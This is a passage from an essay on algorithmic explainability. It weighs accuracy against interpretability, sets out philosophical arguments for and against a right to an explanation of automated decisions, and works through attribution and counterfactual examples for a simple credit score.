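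Hill's second premise is doubtful even if people and machines are equally opaque, because perhaps both should be more transparent. An employer who discovers that its interviewers are rationalising their first impressions has a reason to change how it interviews, as well as a reason to stop assuming that its interviewers are more transparent than software. Many institutions already make up for human opacity with appeals, second opinions and committees, although Zerilli and his co-authors doubt that these work as well as people assume.

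The double-standard argument can help to justify replacing a loan officer with a neural network if the network makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't justify choosing the network over a simple scorecard that is just as accurate, because the scorecard is more transparent than either the network or the loan officer.

### Whether explainable models are less accurate

When the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016, it assumed that accuracy and explanation were in conflict. Hatherley and colleagues report that it described an "inherent tension" between the two. Deep neural networks tended to perform best but were the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, were easier to explain but less accurate.

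Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her case is strongest when the data come in a table whose columns already mean something, such as income, age and missed payments. Once analysts have prepared such data carefully, simple models can often do about as well as deep networks. They may even become more accurate, because a team that can see what its model is doing can notice a badly recorded variable and fix it in the next version. Interpretable models are harder to build for images, since a single pixel means nothing by itself, but Rudin and Joanna Radin point to several networks that researchers made more interpretable without losing much accuracy.

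The wider evidence is mixed. Buijsman reports that four studies from 2020 to 2022, including one on public policy and one on fraud detection, found no clear inverse relationship between measures of accuracy and explainability. Hatherley and colleagues, who want to defend interpretable models, acknowledge that limiting a model's size or using simpler rules often makes it less accurate. These findings are compatible, because the best explainable model can be less accurate at a particular task even if explainable models are not less accurate in general.

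It is hard to tell whether accuracy trades off against interpretability, partly because only accuracy has a standard measure. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, define predictive accuracy by how far, on average, a model's predictions are from the true values in data it did not see during training. Interpretability might mean that people can follow how the model works, or only that someone can offer a reason for its output afterwards. A complex network with an explanation program attached could meet the second definition but not the first, so whether there is a trade-off may depend on which definition a researcher uses.

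Grote and Buchholz add that a conflict between two goals is a real trade-off only if the choice is hard, with each option better in some important way. They think such choices are less common than people assume. Once developers specify what a model is for and where they will use it, they can often find a model that meets both goals, or see that one option is clearly better. For instance, a bank choosing a credit model might find that a scorecard's accuracy is within a fraction of a percentage point of its network's.

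Rudin would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model can match their accuracy. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the opaque model, but it doesn't refute the argument from accuracy. If a hospital tried hard to build an interpretable model and it still missed more tumours than an opaque one, under Rudin's rule the hospital could use the opaque one.

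### Whether accuracy scores count the right errors

An overall accuracy score usually counts all mistakes equally, although some do far more harm than others. Suppose two systems screen the same 1,000 people, 50 of whom have cancer. The opaque system misses 10 cancers and raises 30 false alarms, so it makes 40 mistakes and is 96% accurate. The explainable one misses two cancers and raises 58 false alarms, so it makes 60 mistakes and is 94% accurate. The opaque system raises 28 fewer false alarms but misses eight more cancers. The explainable system is therefore better if missing a cancer is more than three and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and most patients would probably think it is.

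The opaque system could just as easily have had the better numbers, so this is not an argument for explanation as such. But it does show that "fewer errors" in step 2 has to mean less harm from errors, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

A score can also predict an outcome accurately and still be unsafe to use for a decision. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate was a neural network, which rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

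London draws a different lesson from the same case. The network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, so the mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without that care. London would test a system on the exact decision it will inform and use it for nothing else. That would work, but patients might be harmed before a trial exposed the problem. A readable model can reveal the problem before anyone is treated, if someone who knows about asthma reads it.

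Hatherley and colleagues make the more general point that a more accurate diagnosis does not guarantee a healthier patient. A doctor still has to interpret the system's output, decide whether to believe it and discuss it with the patient. Some pathologists told researchers that they only wanted a system to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. For that job, knowing why the system flagged an area may help more than slightly more accurate flags. Experts also tend to reject advice from algorithms, particularly ones that seem opaque, even when they would do better to follow it. Hatherley and colleagues argue that designers should take this tendency into account even if it is mere prejudice, because an accurate system does not help patients if doctors ignore it.

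They therefore suggest that a blanket preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice. In 2023 they could point to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical systems had made patients healthier. A Swedish breast screening study published that year found that one radiologist working with an AI system detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists. Detecting more cancers is closer to what patients want than a benchmark score, but it doesn't show that they live longer.

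The two sides disagree less than the talk of lethal prejudice suggests. London also wants trials that measure clinical results, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits. They disagree mostly about which system to prefer before anyone has done the trials. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote proposes a more specific test, under which opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes a model less likely to work in new settings or leads doctors and machines to make worse decisions together.

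### Accurate systems and accurate decisions

In his reply, Buijsman extends this last concern beyond medicine. He argues that even if only results matter, we should judge people and software together, because people in experiments often ignore good advice and follow bad advice.

Suppose a loan officer working alone gets 12% of cases wrong, an explainable system gets 8% wrong and an opaque one gets 5% wrong. The officer distrusts the opaque system and follows it only half the time, and she cannot tell when it is right. Her error rate is then halfway between 5% and 12%, or 8.5%. She would do better with the explainable system only if she followed it more than seven times in eight. If she followed the opaque system 60% of the time, her error rate would be 7.8%, which is lower than the 8% she would get by always following the explainable system.

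So explanations would have to make people much more willing to take advice, or help them tell good advice from bad. The second would be more valuable, because an officer who rejected only the bad advice would make fewer mistakes than the system itself. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help with this, but accepts that the ones developers can provide now mostly have not helped.

His other argument is that institutions can correct their mistakes. A loan applicant can point out that the lender has her income wrong without knowing how the model used it. But if the facts are right and the reasoning is wrong, she needs to know the reasoning to challenge it. An explainable system might therefore end up with fewer uncorrected mistakes, even if it makes more at first.

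We can work out how many it would have to correct. If a system makes the wrong decision in a share *e* of cases, and appeals catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of cases that remain wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*)

If nobody overrides these same two systems, the explainable one makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the opaque one makes 50. If none of the opaque system's mistakes are caught, the explainable system does better once appeals catch more than 30 of its 80, or 37.5%. But people can successfully challenge some opaque decisions too. If appeals catch 20% of the opaque system's mistakes, 40 remain, and the explainable system does better only if appeals catch more than half of its own.

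Those thresholds are harder to reach than they look, because people appeal only against decisions they dislike, and borrowers don't challenge loans they should have been refused. If half of the explainable system's 80 mistakes are loans to people who will default, appeals can correct at most the other 40, which are wrongful refusals. They would have to correct more than three-quarters of those to pass the first threshold. At the second, even correcting all 40 would only leave the two systems with the same number of mistakes. The calculation also leaves out appeals that overturn correct decisions, and it counts mistakes corrected later as harmless. That is roughly right for a loan delayed by a week but wrong for a tumour missed for a year.

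Corrections could also improve the system itself over time, if its developers learn from them. Suppose they remove a tenth of the explainable system's remaining errors each year, while the opaque system stays at 5%. The explainable system becomes more accurate than the opaque one in the sixth year, but its total number of mistakes since the start stays higher until the eleventh. By then, the people it wrongly refused in the early years have long since suffered the consequences. Buijsman concedes that hoping for targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, since developers often can do little to fix a network except retrain it.

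He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results after all this, there is no objection to it based on results. He doubts this will happen often where people simply accept or reject the system's answer, and recommends giving opaque systems other roles, in which a person can still explain the final decision. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, comes to a similar view. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that nobody can explain.

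## The arguments for a right to an explanation

If an opaque system makes fewer mistakes than any explainable one, a bank or hospital has a good reason to use it. The people affected may still have a right to know how it reached its decisions, because some rights hold even when ignoring them would produce better results overall. For example, the police can't search every house in a street whenever they like, even if doing so would solve more burglaries.

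Establishing a right to an explanation takes more than showing that an explanation would be good to have. Someone might like to know why a dating app suggested one stranger rather than another, but few people would say that the company owes her an answer. Anyone who defends the right has to say why a refused loan or a lost job is different. They also have to say whether the bank or employer must explain its rules beforehand, its reasons for a particular decision, or what justifies the whole system. An objection that defeats one of these rights may not defeat the others.

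### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation* starts from T. M. Scanlon's account of rights. Scanlon sees a right as a limit on what people or institutions may do at their own discretion, which we need because unlimited discretion would lead to unacceptable results. Such limits are a burden on whoever has to respect them, and they can harm other people as well, so each one needs a defence. For explanations, it goes like this:

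1. People have a weighty and widespread interest in informed self-advocacy, and opaque decisions threaten it.
2. Explanations protect this interest better than the alternatives do.
3. Explanations come at a tolerable cost, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement.
4. Therefore, people have a right to explanations.

Informed self-advocacy is a cluster of three abilities. Representation means telling decision-makers about one's interests and values, for example while they are still writing the rules. Agency, in Vredenburgh's sense, means planning around the rules once they exist. Accountability means making decision-makers answer for mistakes and unfair treatment. Planning depends partly on accountability. For example, spending three years building up a credit history makes sense only if you are fairly sure that the lender will apply its own rule and that you can do something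 if it doesn't.

Josef K. has none of these abilities. Nobody consulted him about the law, he can't obey rules he has never seen, and he can't answer a charge that nobody will name. Vredenburgh thinks this is why his execution seems both arbitrary and inevitable.

The teachers in Washington, D.C. had a less extreme version of his problem. When the city set out to improve its schools in 2009, only 8% of its eighth graders were working at grade level in maths, so it had good reason to look for weak teachers. But a teacher who didn't know how IMPACT produced her score couldn't tell what to change in her classroom, point to an error in the score, or argue that it measured the wrong thing. The city may well have been right about some of the teachers it dismissed, but none of them could find out whether their own dismissal was a mistake.

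Vredenburgh limits the right to institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, the people at the top make rules for everyone else and have discretion in applying them, while knowledge of how things work is scattered through the organisation. Those at the top can therefore abuse their power, or use it ignorantly, without those below being able to tell. An institution is non-voluntary if it unavoidably coerces or manipulates people, or if it controls goods so important that staying out isn't a realistic choice. A chess club whose captain picks the team on a whim falls outside the right, because it isn't coercive and members can easily leave. A bank is harder to classify because nobody has to borrow, but it is non-voluntary if people need credit to carry out ordinary plans.

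Inside such institutions, the interest is important because fairness and legitimacy depend on it. Most people think the state may punish someone only if she had a real chance to avoid punishment by obeying the law, and a secret law gives her no such chance. Competition for jobs or university places is unfair if some candidates know what the selectors want and others have to guess.

Vredenburgh's argument implies that a loan applicant can have a right to an explanation even if she was correctly refused and never plans to borrow again, because rights protect interests that people generally have, and a bank can't tell which customers will need an explanation. Similarly, a prisoner has a right to appeal even if he doesn't want to. But the argument doesn't show that this applicant has lost anything by not knowing how the decision was made. It supports a right to know the process without assuming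 that the process has any value apart from its uses.

### What the explanation would contain

Vredenburgh asks what people would need to know to advocate for themselves, rather than starting with a theory of explanation. The answer is the relevant rules, together with either causes or reasons.

People need to know what causes an outcome in order to plan for it. A lender should therefore tell applicants both its rules and what generally helps people to meet them, such as which habits make borrowers more likely to repay. This advice explains what causes repayment, not how the lender's model processed one application. It also discourages people from gaming the system. A university that learns only that a ranking counts its sports halls may build more of them, but if it learns what improves students' lives, it has a reason to do that instead.

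Representation and accountability require a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons in its favour. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public to comment on its plan to repeal net neutrality. Vredenburgh imagines that it had asked only whether internet providers should treat all data equally. Most people would not have known what was at stake, so they could not have given an answer that reflected their interests. The commission has to publish its reasons with a proposed rule, which gives people something to agree or disagree with.

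People can often use a general rule to catch an individual mistake. An Australian government program spread people's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights to check whether they had claimed too much in welfare benefits. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. The program would assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have been earning while she claimed. After campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could see what had gone wrong without an explanation of how the program had handled their own files.

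Many people who receive an explanation will still need help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason for refusal. Under the old system, they could have called a caseworker to find out which form they had forgotten to sign. Vredenburgh therefore thinks institutions should provide free experts and advocates as well as explanations. An advocate who sees hundreds of cases can also spot patterns that no single claimant could.

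How much an institution has to explain depends on what it distributes. When the stakes are high and it imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out any opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to follow the rules. When people compete for benefits, they need only be about equally well placed to understand the criteria, so a rougher explanation is enough. Institutions also have to explain less when people can get the same good in several independent ways, as when banks have to use a variety of credit-scoring models. However, an explanation is of little use without an appeals process.

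### Consent to what nobody can foresee

Other philosophers reach a right to an explanation from different starting points, and these affect who has the right and when. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, derive it from informed consent. They set out consent as a relation with four parts:

*A* consents to *B*'s doing φ to *A* under explanation ψ.

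When someone applies for a credit card on her phone, the terms of service tell her how the company will process her personal data, and she consents on that basis. But the terms can't be complete. Companies use machine learning because it finds patterns that nobody specified in advance, so when the applicant clicks "accept", the company doesn't know what it will infer about her. If consent is valid only when people know what they are agreeing to, hers is worth little.

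Kim and Routledge respond by drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who made a similar point about medicine, where doctors can't list every risk beforehand. They argue that a company asking for consent, like someone making a promise, invites people to trust it over things neither side can foresee. The invitation is genuine only if the company is ready to answer for what happens later, so they conclude that consent carries a right to an explanation afterwards.

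They divide the right to an explanation into two rights. People whom a system has harmed or wronged have a right to a remedial explanation of what happened and why. Others have a right to an updating explanation, so that they can decide whether to keep trusting the company. For example, a student who has used a job-search engine for a year may read that such services can discriminate, and want to know how this one has been using her data.

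The Apple Card case shows why both are needed. When David and Jamie Hansson applied for the card in 2019, he received a credit limit twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, said it did not base decisions on gender. Jamie Hansson could hardly prove that the system had wronged her before she knew how it worked, so she would have struggled to claim a right that only wronged people have. The right to an updating explanation doesn't require that proof.

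Kim and Routledge's trust-based argument applies to some decisions that Vredenburgh's leaves out, such as which advertisements a person sees on a website she could easily stop using. But they accept that the right loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or there is good reason to do without it. The police, for example, don't need a suspect's consent to arrest him. Their argument is therefore weakest where the state uses force, which is where Vredenburgh's is strongest.

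The argument also depends on the premise that readiness to explain gives people a kind of assurance that nothing else can. A company could instead submit to independent audits, or promise to compensate anyone it treats unfairly, and some customers would find that more reassuring than an explanation they couldn't check. A defender might reply that an auditor can vouch for the system as a whole, but that a customer who has trusted a company wants the company itself to answer to her. That is plausible for a family doctor, but less so for a firm with a hundred million customers, most of whom trust it no further than they have to.

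### Understanding one's own situation

Some philosophers base the right to an explanation on respect for people's agency. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act on one's plans and values, from cognitive agency, the ability to work out what to believe about one's own situation.

A woman in Arkansas lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-checking company, ChoicePoint, had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drugs charge. Other companies repeated the mistake. Knowing where the false record came from would have helped her warn the next employer, so she had a claim, based on practical agency, to that information. She also had a claim to have the record corrected, which an explanation alone would not satisfy.

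After an accident in 2015 left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or look after himself, she wanted him to move into her apartment. Her building screened him with a product called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details, even to the manager who then turned him down. He had never been convicted of anything. By the time Arroyo learned the reason, the information was too late to do her much good. On the cognitive argument, the screening company and the landlord had still wronged her by leaving her unable to make sense of something so important in her life. The philosopher Thomas Hill similarly argued that lying can wrong people even when it doesn't change what they do, because it stops them from understanding their situation.

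Only this argument directly supports the applicant who will never borrow again. She can't do anything with an explanation, but she might still want to know what happened to her. The explanation needn't be very detailed. It might be enough for her to learn that an automated system made the decision, which facts it mostly relied on, and what its main weaknesses are. Someone who wants to act on a decision can need much more technical information. Stronger claims can outweigh both kinds of claim to an explanation, and will presumably outweigh an interest in understanding for its own sake more easily than an interest in getting one's son home.

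### Power that people can accept

Seth Lazar and Reuben Binns focus more on the power that institutions exercise through algorithms than on what each decision-subject needs. According to Taylor, Lazar argues that automated decisions intensify existing relations of political power, and that such power must meet a publicity requirement. The people who authorise it must be able to find out whether officials are using it legitimately and with proper authority, which they can't do if nobody can explain the system.

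Binns applies public reason, which John Rawls and others developed to explain how a state can rightly coerce people who disagree about religion and morality. On this view, the state must justify its power with reasons that all of them could accept. Pamuk writes in *Beyond Transparency* that Binns wants institutions to justify algorithmic systems by values that nobody can reasonably reject. A welfare office couldn't defend its fraud-detection model on the grounds that idleness is a sin, but it might appeal to fairness between claimants and taxpayers.

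Vredenburgh asks for less, since the reasons an institution gives for its rules need not convince every reasonable person. But under Lazar's and Binns's arguments, even people about whom the system has never made a decision have a claim to an explanation. A citizen who has never received benefits still shares responsibility for what the welfare office does in her name.

Pamuk objects to public reason because it puts the standard for judging a system beyond political argument. It gives citizens justifications that an idealised version of themselves would accept, when they might prefer to judge the reasons for themselves. Pamuk also argues, against Lazar, that a system that changes who wins and loses across a society should have to meet a higher standard than legality and proper procedure. Both criticisms are about the standard a justification must meet, and all three writers agree that the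 people under a system's power should get one.

### Whether something else would do as well

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure the goods people want from it. The objections that explanations are superfluous or not the best way challenge Vredenburgh's second premise, since she needs explanations to work better than the alternatives.

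Carmen Arroyo's case helps show why someone might find explanations unnecessary. She needed to see the record that CrimSAFE had found. She could then have pointed out that it contained no conviction, even without knowing how the software weighed it. If people can inspect and correct the data, auditors test for discrimination and a human hears appeals, it isn't obvious what an explanation of the model would add.

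Vredenburgh anticipates a version of this objection and answers it using the case of Kyle Behm. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. About eighteen months earlier, a doctor had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The evidence was enough for a complaint, although Behm had no explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people don't have a father who is a lawyer. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. She needs to know the employer's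 reasons to see what is wrong with them.

The story doesn't quite prove this. Having someone in the family who knew the law made the difference for Behm, so one could equally conclude that rejected applicants need advocates more than explanations. An advocate would still need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job, but the employer could explain that once, to the advocate or a regulator, instead of to every applicant. US discrimination law works a little like this, as Vredenburgh notes, because an employer has to justify its hiring practice when the statistics show a troubling pattern.

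Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. Whether rarity matters depends on how much explanations cost and how serious the decision is. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. Data checks and audits catch 150 of the mistakes, and explanations would catch another 30. Since nobody knows in advance which 30 people the explanations will help, the lender has to explain all 10,000 refusals. At £2 each, the explanations cost £20,000, or about £670 for each mistake corrected. That may be too much for a small loan, though not for a mortgage, and few people would think it too much for a decision about deporting someone.

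So the objection is strongest against a universal right to the reasons for every decision. It is weaker against a right that applies only when the stakes are high and a review of the data might miss the mistake. It barely affects a right to know the rules beforehand, because people can't learn from an audit or appeal how to avoid a refusal or a fine in the first place. The cognitive argument also still holds, since only an explanation can help someone understand her situation, but it is an open question whether this interest is weighty enough to justify the burden of providing one.

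### Whether there is anything to report

Taylor's more basic worry is that the explanations people want may not exist. People want explanations so that they can judge whether a decision was fair, keep some control over their lives, and see whether a system is harming society. For these purposes, they often need to know more than which factor made a difference. Suppose YouTube recommends a conspiracy video because it is similar to others the viewer has watched. That sounds harmless, but it sounds worse if the system favours similarity in this case because people who watch conspiracy videos are especially likely to binge on them. Taylor thinks we often need the kind of reason we ask each other for when we want something justified.

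A right to an explanation faces three difficulties. In complex systems, it may be impossible to identify which factors made a difference to a decision. Even if someone could identify them, an automated system has no motives to report, so asking for its reasons may not make sense. And if companies could overcome both problems, they would have to reveal far more about their decisions than anyone has demanded of bank managers or actuaries, which would mean overhauling banking, medicine, education and much else.

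An institution can respect a right to an explanation even if no one can explain the system it uses, because it could have chosen a different one. A restaurant that buys its sauces in unlabelled tubs can't tell an allergic customer what is in them, but that is a reason to buy other sauces. Similarly, a lender that can't explain its neural network might be able to use a scorecard instead. The same reply applies to Karlan and Kugelberg's charge that some explanations are impossible to obtain. The reply fails if every explainable system would do much worse, as it might in detecting tumours. An explanation would still be possible, but providing it would mean missing more cancers, and the dispute would then be about Vredenburgh's third premise.

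The difficulty about motives is less serious for Vredenburgh's argument than it first appears, because the argument doesn't require a machine to have motives. People can supply the reasons that support a decision or rule. Taylor considers whether a system might have reasons "by proxy", from the company that uses it, and answers that companies usually keep those reasons secret as well. But companies could disclose them, and a right to an explanation is partly a demand that they do.

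A lender's managers can say why they use a neural network, why they trained it to predict default, and where they set the cut-off. But if the network has found that people who apply late at night default more often, the managers never decided that this should count, and they may not know why it does. They can justify the system, but the only reason they can give for a particular refusal is that the system produced it. Although Taylor's objection therefore doesn't undermine a right to justification of the system, it casts doubt on a right to the reasons for a single decision whenever that decision came from patterns that nobody chose or understands.

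Taylor proposes that we stop asking for reasons in such cases and judge systems by their results. Taylor compares this to Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what goes on in the minds of men who mistreat them. If a lending system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, whatever the cause.

This works well for discrimination and for harm to society, both of which appear in the figures. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well it would protect people's control over their own lives. A lender could publish what share of applicants it accepts at each level of income and debt, and a rejected applicant could look up people like herself who did better. But the figures might mislead her. If people with store cards get loans more often because they tend to have steady jobs, getting a store card won't help her. Vredenburgh insists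 on causal explanations for this reason, since people can't tell from correlations what would happen if they changed something.

### When nobody can state the criteria in advance

Vredenburgh raises a dilemma for the third premise, that the cost is tolerable. An explanation has to be true, or it will mislead people, and simple enough for them to use. If a decision depends on hundreds of interacting factors, a simple account will leave out too much, and only an expert could use a full one. Tailoring an account to each person would avoid this but would be very expensive.

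Vredenburgh responds that institutions can keep the accuracy of a complex system by using it to make decisions, and use a simpler set of rules to explain them. The rules only need to be approximately true, and experts can help people apply them free of charge. Vredenburgh points out that the law already makes employers, lenders and public bodies explain many of their decisions, as evidence that the burden is bearable.

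Rules that only approximate a network can't explain all of its decisions. Suppose a lender publishes simple rules that give the same answer as its network for 95% of applicants. Out of 10,000 applicants, 500 get a decision that the rules don't explain, and some of these people are refused despite meeting every published condition. The lender could have a human review those refusals, which would make the explanation useful even where it is false. But if it always followed the published rules instead, it would lose whatever extra accuracy the network had.

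In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz develop this problem into an objection to basing a general right to an explanation on self-advocacy. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that somebody independent can check it. An explanation can be both when the criteria are fixed in advance. In open-ended settings, decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go along, and reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy. They argue that this conflict occurs in human decisions and that a structurally similar one occurs in AI systems.

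A head teacher with twenty years of interviewing experience may be good at recognising which applicants for a drama post will keep the attention of fourteen-year-olds, without being able to say how she does it. If she has to give reasons that an outsider can verify, she will tend to fall back on degrees and years of experience, which are easy to check but may be worse predictors. Similarly, a network trained on thousands of past appointments may choose well without providing reasons that can be verified. Requiring full explanations would make the decisions worse, and the other applicants, the school and its pupils would all have grounds to complain. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to what they call thick explanation. Where institutions do owe people such an explanation, they owe it for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

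The objection assumes that unexplained decisions are more accurate, and someone has to be able to check that. A school can see how well its new drama teacher does, but a parole board can't find out how the prisoners it kept inside would have behaved if it had released them. When nobody can verify the reasons or the results, a decision-maker's confidence in their own judgement is a weak argument against requiring an explanation.

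Many important decisions are also not open-ended in this way. Legislators decide in advance who qualifies for a pension and what counts as burglary, and an official who finds a better predictor of who deserves a pension should not use it. For decisions like these, people still have the right to know the rules beforehand and to learn how officials applied them. The disagreement with Vredenburgh about hiring is narrower than it looks, because she already allows rougher explanations when people compete for benefits. Credit is a harder case because Vredenburgh describes US law as treating it like an entitlement, with an explanation due for every refusal, yet lenders have to discover from data what predicts default. A lender could publish which kinds of information it uses and what it is trying to predict, but it couldn't honestly promise a loan to anyone who meets a stated list of conditions.

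### Explaining the system instead of the decision

Several of these objections are weaker against the right to a justification of the whole system than against the other rights. Pamuk argues that citizens should want such a justification from a government anyway, and that explanations of individual decisions can make their position worse.

A popular kind of individual explanation describes what a person could have changed to get a different result. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. News organisations reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. Pamuk imagines the government telling a student that she would have kept her visa if she had left certain phrases about Israel and the Palestinians out of her posts. That explanation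 would be true, and other students could act on it, but it would also frighten them into silence without giving anyone a reason to think the policy was justified.

The explanation helps people get what they want but also gives the government more power over how they live. Parents whose child has been taken into care would do almost anything an algorithm suggested to get the child back, including moving house, whether or not the suggestion made sense to them. Pamuk argues that publishing the model's technical details doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary people would depend on experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that build the systems.

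Pamuk lists five things that a government could justify: the decision in an individual case, the rule or algorithm, the system's target, how developers trained the system and how well it meets that target, and its effects on society. Most explanation techniques deal with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three, which depend on choices that people made and can defend in ordinary language. For "Catch and Revoke", officials would have to say how they defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used to train the model, and how many innocent students they were willing to expel for each real sympathiser they caught.

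Britain had a dispute of this kind in 2020, after the government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic. Officials used an algorithm, though not a machine-learning one, to assign grades from each school's past results and its ranking of its own pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Telling one of them that she would have done better with a higher class rank would not have addressed what was in dispute. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the national spread of grades close to earlier years. The public could then connect that aim to the pupils it had harmed. Protests followed, and both the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. Pamuk adds that the algorithm met Lazar's requirements,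 since it was properly authorised, followed rules and didn't discriminate on any legally prohibited ground.

People needed an explanation to judge the pattern of grades, because it was open to more than one reading. State schools might have lost out because the algorithm had corrected for their teachers' generous predictions. To tell whether this was a correction or an injustice, people had to know what the designers were trying to do and what they had traded away. Someone who agrees with Taylor could still use this case to argue against a right to an explanation, because the pattern was what made people angry, and they could see it without one. Results can show that a system needs justifying, but people still have to hear the justification before they can judge it.

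Karlan and Kugelberg object that defenders of a right to an explanation demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of science policy. Governments set air-quality limits and approve vaccines using models that few people could follow, and hardly anyone says this violates citizens' rights. Pamuk can reply that her proposal requires the same justification that citizens already expect when a government changes welfare benefits or the budget. A machine-learning system that decides which families social workers will investigate is a new policy, and officials should have to defend it as one. Vredenburgh can make a similar reply, since her argument applies to any opaque bureaucracy, whether or not it uses computers.

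Even so, a justification of the system can't replace the other rights. Pamuk's argument is about governments, and a bank's customers can't vote out its directors. The argument also holds only if the public cares enough to protest and officials have something to fear from protest. The British school-leavers had parents who could vote, but the foreign students who lost their visas had no vote in the United States. A public defence of the policy would have helped them only if enough Americans took up their cause. If the software had mistaken a student for a Hamas supporter after they shared a news report about the group, the student would first need to know which post it had flagged.

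## Whether an AI system can give a true account of its decision

A student who lost her visa because software flagged one of her posts needs to know which post it was. If the explanation names the wrong one, she will waste her appeal defending a post that didn't affect the decision. Developers can get explanations by testing how a model's output changes with its inputs, by having a language model write out its reasoning, or by examining the activity inside a network. How accurately these explanations describe the way the model reached its decision depends on the method, and even more on how complicated the model is.

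### A score anyone can work out

Suppose a lender in Dublin uses this model:

score = 2 × income (in units of €10,000) − 3 × missed payments + years in current job

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant earns €30,000, has missed two payments and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 6 − 6 + 2 = 2, so the lender refuses her.

Feature attribution divides a result among the facts, or features, that went into it. A fact can only raise or lower a score relative to some other value, so we compare the applicant with the lender's average applicant, who earns €40,000, has missed one payment, has been in the same job for three years and scores 8. For each fact, we multiply the difference between the two applicants by the model's weight for that fact.

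| Fact | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000s) | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Years in job | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Score | 2 | 8 | | −6 |

The attributions add up to −6, which is exactly the gap between the two scores.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The applicant is three points short, so she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment or €15,000 more income. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing how its model works.

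Both explanations are faithful, and anyone can check them by hand, but they leave out most of what the applicant might want to dispute. Suppose one of the missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name. With the right record, the applicant would have scored 5 and got the loan. The attribution of −3 for missed payments would still be accurate, because the model did use the figure 2, even though the decision was mistaken.

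Neither explanation shows her whether the weights are defensible. The model counts one missed payment as heavily as €15,000 of income or three years in a job, and it treats a forgotten phone bill like a missed mortgage payment. The lender's data may support this, or the points for years in a job may mostly penalise people who have taken time off to look after children. To find out, someone would have to compare the weights with repayment records and then decide whether using those weights is fair.

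The attributions also depend on the comparison. Suppose the lender compares her with a borderline applicant who earns €40,000, has missed two payments, has been in her job for three years and scores exactly 5. The attributions are now −2 for income, 0 for missed payments and −1 for years in the job. Missed payments had looked like the biggest factor, but now they contribute nothing. Both sets of figures are correct, so a lender that wanted to draw attention away from one of its criteria could choose a comparison that makes that criterion's attribution small.

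The lender has a similar choice about which counterfactual to report. Three more years in the job would also have been enough, and so would €5,000 more income combined with two more years. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, and few people can get a 50% pay rise, so the most useful advice might be to stay in her job and wait. Software often looks for the smallest change, but somebody has to decide how many euros are equivalent to a year. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that counterfactual explanations also give people only weak grounds for getting a decision overturned.

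### From exact sums to estimates

The Dublin model deducts three points for every missed payment. In a neural network, the effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's income, the age of the account and hundreds of other facts, so there is no fixed weight to multiply by.

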